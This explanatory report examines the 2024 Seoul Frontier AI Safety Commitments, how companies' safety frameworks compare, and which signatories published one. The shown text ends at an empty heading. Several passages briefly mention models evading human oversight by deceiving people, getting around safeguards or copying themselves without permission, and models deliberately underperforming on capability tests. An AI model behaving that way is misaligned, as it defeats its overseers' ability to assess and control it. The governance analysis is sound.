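# The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments and whether they led companies to common safety frameworks

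## What did the companies agree to in Seoul, and what came before it?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) are a voluntary pledge by companies that develop frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of their time. Sixteen companies made the pledge on 21 May 2024, at the opening of the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea co-hosted. Four more joined later. The central promise was that each signatory would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy on how a company identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models.

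Seoul was the second of these summits. The first took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and most of the ideas in the Seoul text had already appeared in a paper the British government published a few days before it. Three of the sixteen companies already had their own safety frameworks when they signed.

### How a safety framework works

A company writing a safety framework cannot know when one of its future models will become dangerous, so it promises that if a model turns out to have a certain capability, the company will take certain precautions before going further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, treats these "if-then commitments" as a key part of such frameworks.

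For example, a company can test whether a new model would help someone plan a biological weapon by recruiting people with little laboratory training, giving some of them the model and the others only a search engine, and measuring how much further the first group gets with a planning task. The company sets a threshold beforehand. In one version of Anthropic's framework, excerpted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a model crosses the threshold when it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use such weapons. The company must then add safeguards: filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and tighter security around the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone stealing the model would need to copy.

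Anthropic switched on safeguards of this kind in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) later explained that its models had come to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. In such cases Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, without knowing for certain whether a model had crossed the threshold.

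### The British paper of October 2023

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, asked the leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. They did so on 27 October. The same day, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what a good policy might contain.

The paper covers nine processes: responsible capability scaling; model evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave); reporting and information sharing; security controls, including for model weights; a channel through which outsiders can report vulnerabilities; labels for AI-generated material; research on the risks of AI; monitoring for misuse; and controls on training data. Many leading companies had already committed to six of these in July 2023. Responsible capability scaling was not among the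 six, and it is the process that reappears most clearly in the Seoul text. It consists of seven practices:

1. Assess risks thoroughly before developing or deploying a model, and keep monitoring afterwards.
2. Fix thresholds in advance that limit how much risk is acceptable.
3. Commit in advance to specific extra safeguards at each threshold, then assess the risk that remains.
4. Fit the safeguards to the stage of development and deployment, since people may use a model in ways nobody intended.
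5. Prepare to pause if a model reaches a threshold and the agreed safeguards are not in place.
6. Share details of risk assessments and safeguards with governments and other AI companies.
7. Set up internal accountability, and let outsiders verify it.

Some of the details under these headings are demanding. Thresholds should be based on observations specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. Companies should inform the government when a model reaches a threshold, and again before they deploy it. To prepare for a pause, they should warn customers that they might lose access.

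None of this was binding. The government described the paper as a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies, and wrote that it was not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies.

The UK government's companion list, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety: companies AI safety policies* (2023), names seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A UK government press release from the same day, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, names all of them except Inflection.

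Fifteen researchers then graded those six policies against the paper. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, counted 42 practices and gave each policy two points for every practice it met, one for a "maybe" and none for a failure. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. These scores deserve some caution because the review was quick, weighted every practice equally, and graded what the companies had written rather than what they did. The finding on capability scaling is more reliable because it rests on the simple fact that only Anthropic had published a policy on it. Google DeepMind was still preparing one, OpenAI had announced one, and Microsoft pointed to OpenAI's unfinished draft.

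The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, was harsher. Its *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) judged none of the policies close to adequate, though some were importantly better than others. It also faulted the government for leaving out independent risk assessments. That criticism is a little unfair, because the government's paper does recommend that outsiders evaluate models before release.

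### Three frameworks that predate Seoul

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is dated 19 September 2023, more than five weeks before the British paper. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed its own models at level 2, for early signs of dangerous abilities that are not yet useful to an attacker. Level 3 brought much stricter security and testing, and Anthropic left level 4 for later. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the British request, highlights the company's commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models. Anthropic credited the general approach to ARC Evals, the evaluation group that later became METR.

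OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. The framework (OpenAI, 2023) covered four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Each was graded low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored medium or lower after safeguards, and could develop it further only if it scored high or lower.

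Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul pledge. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes three steps in which the company identifies the minimum abilities a model would need to play a part in severe harm, tests its models often enough to get early warning of those abilities, and applies a plan of safeguards when the warning comes. It says the framework follows the approach of "Responsible Capability Scaling", the British paper's term. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company would discuss the framework in Seoul the following week, so the early date is only weak evidence that the framework owed nothing to the summit.

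These three policies already had much in common before the companies signed the Seoul commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found that all three included dangerous capabilities to watch for, safeguards to match, and conditions for halting development and deployment. METR counted no other detailed policies among the sixteen signatories at the time of the summit.

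### What the Seoul text contains

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) opens with the companies' promise to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the summit in France. Each company is to use its framework to show that it has met the other commitments. Companies may change their approaches as the science develops, provided they explain the changes publicly. The document also lists good practices, most of them familiar from 2023, including red teaming, protecting unreleased weights, rewarding outsiders who find flaws, and helping users recognise AI-generated audio and images.

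The core of the commitments is eight numbered paragraphs grouped under three outcomes. The companies agreed to manage risks effectively (paragraphs I to V), be accountable for doing so (VI), and be suitably transparent to outsiders, including governments (VII and VIII).

In Paragraph I, companies agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work, along with results from outside evaluators where appropriate.

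Under paragraph II, each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It then checks whether a model has crossed a threshold and monitors how close it is to one. Companies should draw on input from trusted actors, which can include their home governments, and keep the thresholds in line with any relevant international agreements those governments have joined. They should also explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. The text contains no numbers and names no particular danger, so each company decides which risks are severe and what level of risk is intolerable.

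A company may define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or a mix of these, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed it. If the threshold is a level of risk, such as a certain yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack, a company that exceeds it can get back under it by adding safeguards. Safeguards do not bring a model back under a capability threshold, because a filter on its answers does not remove information about pathogens from the model. A company whose model crosses a capability threshold therefore has to apply safeguards and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI handled this by giving two scores, one before safeguards and one after.

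Paragraph III requires companies to explain how they will choose and apply safeguards to keep risks within the thresholds. Its examples are changes to a system's behaviour and strong security for unreleased weights.

Paragraph IV contains the pause pledge. Companies describe the process they will follow when a model's risks reach a threshold, and they continue developing and deploying it only if they assess that the residual risk, meaning the risk left after safeguards, would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can achieve that. Because the pledge covers development as well as deployment, keeping such a model in-house would not satisfy it. The British paper had pointed out that some models may be dangerous merely to possess, since a thief could take an unreleased model's weights.

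Still, the pledge is narrower than the word "pause" suggests. A company that reaches a threshold may continue if it adds adequate safeguards. The company itself also sets the threshold, estimates the residual risk and decides whether the extreme case has been reached.

Anthropic had made a pause commitment before Seoul but dropped it from its framework in February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund explain the company's reasoning that a developer who stops alone falls behind rivals who may be less careful. The change troubled them less than it might have, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely, and partly because the commitment had always included an escape clause that applied if competitors lacked similar safeguards. Whether the change breaks paragraph IV is arguable, since the Seoul text allows approaches to evolve with a public explanation, and Anthropic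 gave one.

Under paragraph V, companies agree to keep investing in their ability to carry out the earlier commitments, and to take account of emerging best practice and international standards. Under VI, they adhere to the first five paragraphs by assigning roles, responsibilities and enough resources. Under VII, they tell the public how they are implementing the commitments, except where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld details with trusted actors such as their home governments, "as appropriate". Under VIII, they explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it. On a literal reading, a company could satisfy paragraph VIII by stating that no outsider takes part.

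Nearly everything in the eight paragraphs of the Seoul commitments has a counterpart in the British menu. The commitments omit some of the menu's more specific details, such as thresholds that independent observers would agree on and notifying the government each time a model reaches one. But sixteen companies signed the same text, whereas seven had earlier submitted separate answers.

The pledge is voluntary, with no body to check compliance and no penalty for a breach. In the UK government's press release announcing it, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge but said regulation would have to accompany it, and Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, called it a foundation for domestic regulation. There was already some reason to doubt voluntary promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI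 firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let outsiders test their models before release, and that three of them, according to an April 2024 Politico report, had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access.

### Who signed

| Home country | Original signatories, 21 May 2024 | Added to the list, 7 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
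| China | Zhipu.ai | 01.AI, MiniMax |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

The date in the last column is when the UK government updated its public list, on the Friday before the Paris summit. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the four newcomers that day. The government gave no separate signing dates, so any of the four may have agreed earlier. Public evidence suggests that the two Chinese newcomers agreed not long before the update, because in January 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) still mentioned only Zhipu and was discussing whether more Chinese firms might sign in Paris. Magic, a small Californian developer of coding models, had published a framework in July 2024 (*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, 2024), about seven months before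 its name appeared on the list.

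## Were companies asked to adopt a common framework, or only to publish one?

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to a common outline for their frameworks. Every framework would cover the same headings, but each company would fill them in its own way and set its own thresholds. The governments behind the commitments could have asked for publication alone, which any document about severe risks would satisfy, or for common thresholds, with the same limits for every company and the same response when a model reached one.

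### What the wording requires

The signatories agreed to use their frameworks to show how they had met the other commitments, so publishing a framework was not enough by itself. The verbs in the UK government's text roughly indicate what companies must write down. Companies are to "set out" thresholds, "articulate" how they will choose safeguards, "set out explicit processes" for a model that reaches a threshold, and "explain" what part outsiders play, if any. A framework that lacks one of these is incomplete. Other paragraphs mostly concern conduct, such as testing models and assigning staff, and a company could meet them without writing much. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* likewise treats the commitments as a list of elements that frameworks should include.

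The commitments offer much less support for common thresholds. Each company sets its own, chooses what kind to use, and may change its approach later if it publishes its reasons. The commitments justify this freedom by citing the "evolving state of the science", but they do not require the published reasons to be scientific or forbid a company to loosen its limits.

Two clauses encourage the companies to adopt similar frameworks. Under paragraph V, they "take into account" emerging best practice and international standards, though a company can consider a standard and decide against it. The standards also offered little help. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a comparison published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, found that existing standards are often abstract, were not designed with frontier AI in mind, and are updated too slowly for the technology.

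The other, stronger clause is in paragraph II and says that a company's thresholds should align with relevant international agreements that its home government has joined. In May 2024 this added little, because the treaties on chemical and biological weapons ban the weapons without specifying how much information about them a model may contain. But if governments later agreed on thresholds for AI, the clause would give companies a reason to adopt them without signing anything new. The day after the companies' pledge, ministers announced a plan to work on such thresholds.

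### What ministers said in Seoul

In the UK government's announcement of 21 May 2024, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said the pledge "sets a precedent for global standards on AI safety", referring to standards still to come. Minister Lee of South Korea expected the commitments to become best practice across the industry. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union were less enthusiastic in their joint declaration that day (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). They call for interoperable approaches to governing AI but only "note" the companies' commitments.

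The experts quoted in the British announcement of the pledge emphasized different things. Beth Barnes, founder of METR, called international agreement on "red lines" vital and was glad that companies would set out theirs. Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto praised the pledge's flexibility. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to speed up the creation of shared standards. Yi Zeng, director of the Center for Long-term AI in China, welcomed the pledge and said that thresholds "need to be interoperable", which the pledge did not require.

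### The plan for thresholds shared by governments

On 22 May, 27 countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented the statement as the first agreement between countries "to develop shared risk thresholds" and as a step in a wider push for global standards.

In the statement itself, ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. The deadline applied to proposals, and nobody promised to adopt them.

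The ministers were more specific than the companies' text, which names no dangers. They named models that could meaningfully help non-state actors develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting around safeguards, or copying themselves without permission.

Donelan, the technology secretary, said companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work out together where risks become severe. On her account, even if the plan had succeeded, companies would have kept an important decision. For example, governments might have agreed that a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous without safeguards, but each company would still have judged whether its own safeguards were good enough to release such a model.

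China took part in the discussions but did not sign the statement. Under the alignment clause, an agreement among the signatories would therefore have applied to Zhipu, the one Chinese company in the original sixteen, only if China had joined that agreement.

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, saw the ministers' plan as a sign that governments were willing to challenge limits that industry had set for itself. The paper appeared in the month of the Paris summit, where governments showed little of that willingness. The governments' AI safety institutes had issued a joint statement in November 2024. According to the summary in AGORA's *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), it called for risk assessments to be actionable, transparent, comprehensive,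 multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. Those qualities don't specify how much risk is too much.

The Paris statement then dropped the subject. The text sent to delegations for adoption, in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), contains no thresholds and no plan to produce any. It commends the two earlier summits and notes "the voluntary commitments launched there". Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reported that 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The United Kingdom had co-hosted the summit where the plan for thresholds began.

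By the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, the agenda had moved further away from safety. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a shift towards spreading and using AI, and says the United States opposed formal structures for governing it globally. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* reports that companies also made two new voluntary commitments there, the first on evidence about how people use AI. The second was on testing models in more languages, according to New Kerala's *India Unveils New Delhi AI Commitments for Inclusive Global Tech Future*.

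### Guidance from the AI Safety Institute

Governments had set no shared thresholds, and the main official help for companies came from Britain's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In November 2024, the institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI held an invitation-only conference near San Francisco for about 100 people from signatory companies and research organisations. The UK government's *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit* described the conference as a forum for exchanging ideas on best practice.

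The call for submissions, reproduced in the AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, followed the Seoul commitments more or less paragraph by paragraph. Four months after Seoul, the institute asked how companies currently define thresholds, how anyone could check that they are adequate, and "Who should set thresholds and why?" Common thresholds would have required an answer to the last question, which the institute was still treating as open.

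Three of the institute's researchers then wrote a guide, *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025), which summarises what companies, governments and researchers think about how to write an effective framework. It groups the practices under risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance.

The paper is mainly descriptive. It presents itself as an overview and "a starting point for further discussion", and it sets no minimum that a framework must meet. But its summary of how to write an effective framework implies some advice, and companies had a reason to consider it because they had agreed in paragraph V to take emerging best practice into account. The paper appeared online on 5 February 2025, five days before the Paris summit opened, so it could influence later revisions more than any first framework due that week.

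### The G7's common questionnaire

Governments have sought comparable answers from AI companies under a different voluntary scheme. In 2023 the G7, a group of large advanced economies, produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima code. On 7 February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that works on economic policy, launched a reporting framework intended to monitor how companies apply the code and yield "comparable information" (OECD, 2025). The OECD named 13 companies that had pledged to report, including five Seoul signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

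The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains that the questions follow the code's 11 actions and cover matters such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. In the first version, every participant answered the same questionnaire. Each Seoul signatory instead writes and arranges its own document, so readers have to search each one for the matching passage. But the questionnaire is no stricter about limits, because a company can answer it fully by describing what it does, without accepting anyone else's threshold.

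Twenty organisations took part in the first round, which the OECD published in April 2025. They all answered the same questions, but the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* described comparability across the reports as "sometimes limited". Participants asked for a shared glossary and more structured response options. Comparison was difficult partly because the participants ranged from frontier developers to small teams working on regional language models. The Seoul signatories had more in common, so a questionnaire might have worked better for them.

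The OECD (2026) launched a second version in May 2026, which distinguishes between model developers, application developers and those who deploy AI, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. More than 50 organisations, including OpenAI and a preparatory school, had pledged to use it.

### Reasons to leave the content to companies

The best reason for not setting common thresholds is that nobody knew enough to write good ones. The AI Security Institute said in its call for submissions that the science of AI safety was young. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the institute later wrote in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety* that nobody yet knows how to make safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular system is safe, robust for frontier AI. It is unclear, for example, how far developers can rely on tests of what a model can do, or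 whether future models might deliberately underperform on them. A government that fixed a limit in 2024 might have tied it to a test that soon stopped measuring anything useful.

Numerical limits on risk are also difficult to use because, as Raman and colleagues point out, estimates of rare or unprecedented catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may produce a very broad range of plausible values instead of a clear threshold.

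Bengüsu Özcan of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, argues in *AI risk thresholds* that imperfect thresholds protect the public better than none while the science matures. She notes that experts in radiology and food safety have set interim limits by consensus where data were scarce. Her interim thresholds for AI would combine the computing power used to train a model with its abilities, such as helping to synthesise biological agents, replicating itself, and rewriting its own code. Governments would revise the thresholds as knowledge improved. Raman and colleagues similarly call for "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety, but they do not draw explicit red lines themselves.

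This reply rebuts the claim that governments could do nothing until the science matured. They could have agreed on a short list of dangerous abilities, and the ministers in Seoul had already written part of one. The reply does less to show that governments could have agreed on how much of each ability is too much, which companies would need to know to apply the same limit.

Differences between companies' products are another argument for letting each company write its own framework. METR observes that NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks emphasise domain-specific risks instead of focusing only on catastrophic ones. On the day of the pledge, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had listed disinformation, data security and bias among the most pressing concerns. A company that releases its model's weights also needs different safeguards from one that keeps them on its own servers, because outsiders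 can remove a filter from a model they have downloaded.

But these differences mostly justify different safeguards and attention to different risks. They are a poor reason for different limits on the same risk, because a pathogen released with a model's help does the same harm regardless of which company built the model or for which customers.

Letting companies try different approaches also allows them to copy whatever works, which a common rule adopted too early would prevent. OpenAI's Anna Makanju welcomed the pledge partly for its emphasis on refining approaches as the science develops. But it is difficult to tell which approach worked better when every company reports in its own way. Companies that are free to experiment can also weaken their commitments, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pause commitment in 2026.

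### Reasons to want common content

Suppose one company promises not to release a model that would give a novice significant help in making a pathogen. Another promises not to release a model that would raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack by more than a certain amount. To tell which promise is stricter, an outsider would need to know how many novices are likely to try, how often the model's help would turn failure into success, and how many people would die. The Seoul text does not require either company to publish those estimates. Garfinkel hoped the commitments would help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. The public can check a company against its own framework, but a company can pass that check by setting an easy threshold.

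Organisations that took part in the Hiroshima reporting objected strongly to ranking the reports, telling the OECD that it could penalise honesty and deter participation. This is a real danger in a voluntary scheme, because a company that admits to a weakness may look worse than one that keeps quiet. But organisations that might rank badly also have an interest in opposing rankings. Their objection to rankings is also not a reason against asking every company to define its terms in the same way or to say which test it uses for each threshold.

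The other worry is that companies left to define "intolerable" for themselves will make promises too vague to break. Raman and colleagues argue that without a common definition or scale for such risks, anyone setting a threshold starts from an incomplete premise. For example, a company could promise to halt if a model posed an "unacceptable" biological risk, but avoid ever having to halt by not defining "unacceptable".

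The Seoul text can fairly be read as ruling out a framework that makes only a vague promise. Paragraph II calls for specific examples of intolerable situations and an explanation of how the company chose its thresholds, and it adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed one. Holding a company to those terms would not require identical limits for everyone. But the governments gave nobody the job of applying them, so it was left to each company, and any outsider who cared to check, to judge whether its framework was specific enough.

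## Which signatories kept the promise?

Twelve of the twenty signatories have published a safety framework. Ten of them were among the original sixteen signatories, and the other two, Magic and NVIDIA, joined later. When the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, nine of the original sixteen had a finished framework and xAI had a draft.

The table draws mainly on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of what the signatories have published. That list names the same twelve companies as METR's December 2025 comparison. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has later evidence on seven of the signatories, up to 3 June 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. An asterisk marks the four companies that joined after the original sixteen.

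| Signatory | Framework | First published | By 10 February 2025? | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | Yes | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 (beta) | Yes | Version 2 in December 2025; still public in June 2026 |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | Yes | Version 3.0 in December 2025; still public in June 2026 |
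| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Mid-2024 | Yes | Public in December 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Early February 2025 | Yes | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2, by June 2026 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Early February 2025 | Yes | Public in December 2025 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Early February 2025 | Yes | Public in December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Early February 2025 | Yes | Public in December 2025 |
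| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | 10 February 2025 | Yes | Public in December 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | 10 February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) | Draft only | Public in June 2026 |
| Magic* | AGI Readiness Policy | July 2024 | Yes | Public in December 2025 |
| NVIDIA* | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Early 2025 | Unclear | Public in December 2025 |
| IBM | Summary of existing AI governance practices | By March 2025 | No full framework | Partial |
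| Samsung Electronics | On-device AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 | No full framework | Partial |
| Mistral AI | None | | No | None in June 2026 |
| Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) | None | | No | None in June 2026 |
| Inflection AI | None | | No | None on METR's list |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | | No | None on METR's list |
| 01.AI* | None | | No | None on METR's list |
| MiniMax* | None | | No | None on METR's list |

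Of the nine companies that published their safety frameworks on time, four had done so in 2023 or 2024. Another four published in the last days before the Paris summit, and Amazon published on the day it opened.

### The companies without a framework

Mistral may have a framework that the public cannot see. It has signed the EU Code of Practice, a 2025 code that AI companies can use to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the code must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). But a framework that only regulators can read would not meet the Seoul promise to publish one.

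Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the company replied that the index penalises open models, whose users can download the weights and add whatever safety controls they need. Openness may justify different safeguards, but it does not explain why Mistral has published no framework, since Meta had also released model weights and still wrote one.

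None of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax, is among the twelve. Zhipu (now called Z.ai, according to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre) still had no framework in June 2026. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes China's compulsory security assessments before a public release, and a domestic pledge that seventeen companies signed in December 2024 to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. But the paper recommends that regulators start requiring frameworks with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which suggests that the existing measures are no substitute for such frameworks. The three signatories had agreed to the Seoul text in addition to whatever Chinese law required of them.

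### Why counts of compliance differ

IBM and Samsung are borderline cases. In its March comparison, METR (2025) said both had published "similar documents" in response to Seoul. METR's running list separates them from the twelve, because IBM summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's document concerns AI that runs on devices such as phones. Including both would bring the total to fourteen signatories, but twelve fits the Seoul text better, since the companies promised a framework "focused on severe risks".

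The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, checked whether each of the original sixteen signatories had fulfilled every component of the pledge. Nine days after the deadline, it reported that ten had not, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. It gave six companies an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. Its announcement doesn't name the six, but they are probably the six original signatories that had no full framework by METR's count. If so, four companies that had published frameworks also fell short. The grades involve a good deal of judgement, and Tyler Johnston, the group's executive director, called them one opinionated take.

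The pause pledge in paragraph IV covers both developing and deploying a model. In its December 2025 comparison of the twelve frameworks, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six had both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's had neither. By this narrower test, half of the companies that published a framework left out part of what they had agreed to include.

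Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, applied an even stricter standard. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the totals ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere. A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, because the Seoul commitments did not require companies to manage risk as a nuclear operator would. But they also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision. With wording this vague, an outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken its promise.

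### xAI's draft

xAI met the deadline with a document marked as a draft and said it would publish a revised version within three months. It missed that date too. The final framework appeared in August 2025, six months after the summit.

xAI's framework is easier to check than most in one respect, because readers can compare a published score with a published limit. METR notes that xAI relies heavily on numerical results from standard tests, whereas most companies describe their thresholds in words.

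xAI could still release a model that exceeds the limit. It introduces its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize". The Future of Life Institute (2025) also drew attention to a passage in which xAI argues that the expected benefits of deploying a model "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark".

Paragraph IV lets a company continue only if it judges the remaining risk to be below its threshold, and it makes no allowance for benefits. xAI's position has some merit, because a single test is a crude measure of danger and a company might have good evidence that a high score is misleading. But a company that wants to overrule its own test also needs to explain who may do so and on what grounds. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index found no defined decision-maker in xAI's framework and called its thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI eventually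 published a framework, but it kept little of the pledge to pause.

### Frameworks with conditions attached

Google and Meta published on time, but each qualified its promises in a way that the Seoul text does not mention.

In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google argued that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them. It added that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Meta promised to limit access to its most dangerous models to a small number of experts and to protect those models from theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable".

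Johnston objected that Meta's wording amounts to saying it will act if doing so is in its interest, which is how companies already decide everything. He asked sarcastically whether he had missed a line in the Seoul commitments that let companies abandon their promises when rivals behave worse or when keeping them costs too much. He would accept such policies as statements of intent if companies labelled them that way.

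Paragraph IV contains no exception for what competitors do, and commercial interests come up only in paragraph VII, where they can justify keeping some information private. Google's condition weakens the pledge more than Meta's because it applied to the protocols as a whole, including whatever they required when safeguards failed. Meta qualified one safeguard, limiting security to what it considered affordable. If that security was too weak to protect a dangerous model, paragraph IV would still require Meta to stop, and Meta promised in its framework to stop developing a model whose critical risks it could not mitigate.

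A company can also set thresholds that depend on what its competitors have released. Meta defined its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival had already released a model that gave the same help with a biological weapon, Meta's model might stay under the threshold. The Seoul text permits this, since each company chooses its own thresholds. The usual defence is that withholding one model protects nobody when an equally dangerous one is freely available. But once one company released a dangerous model, every other company could use that argument to release its own. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could lead the whole industry to lower its standards together.

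A conditional framework can fulfil the promise to publish, but it does not fulfil paragraph IV if the condition allows the company to go ahead with a model whose risks exceed the company's threshold.

### Anthropic's change of policy

For a time, Anthropic's policy was worded very much like paragraph IV. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks at acceptable levels.

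Williams and Freund show that the escape clause in that commitment widened over time. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. By the Seoul deadline, Anthropic's pledge depended on its rivals much as Google's did, although Anthropic put the condition in a footnote.

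*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, Anthropic's rewrite of 24 February 2026, went further by separating what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry. For a model that could significantly help a well-equipped team create a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that any developer make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security good enough to resist very capable thieves. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as those it already has, extended to more uses, and policy proposals for detecting such threats early.

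Anthropic's main reason was the danger of falling behind less careful rivals, which it said would also make it lose the ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Williams and Freund report a second, less familiar and perhaps more persuasive reason. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it. Semafor noted that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

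#### What remains of the pause pledge

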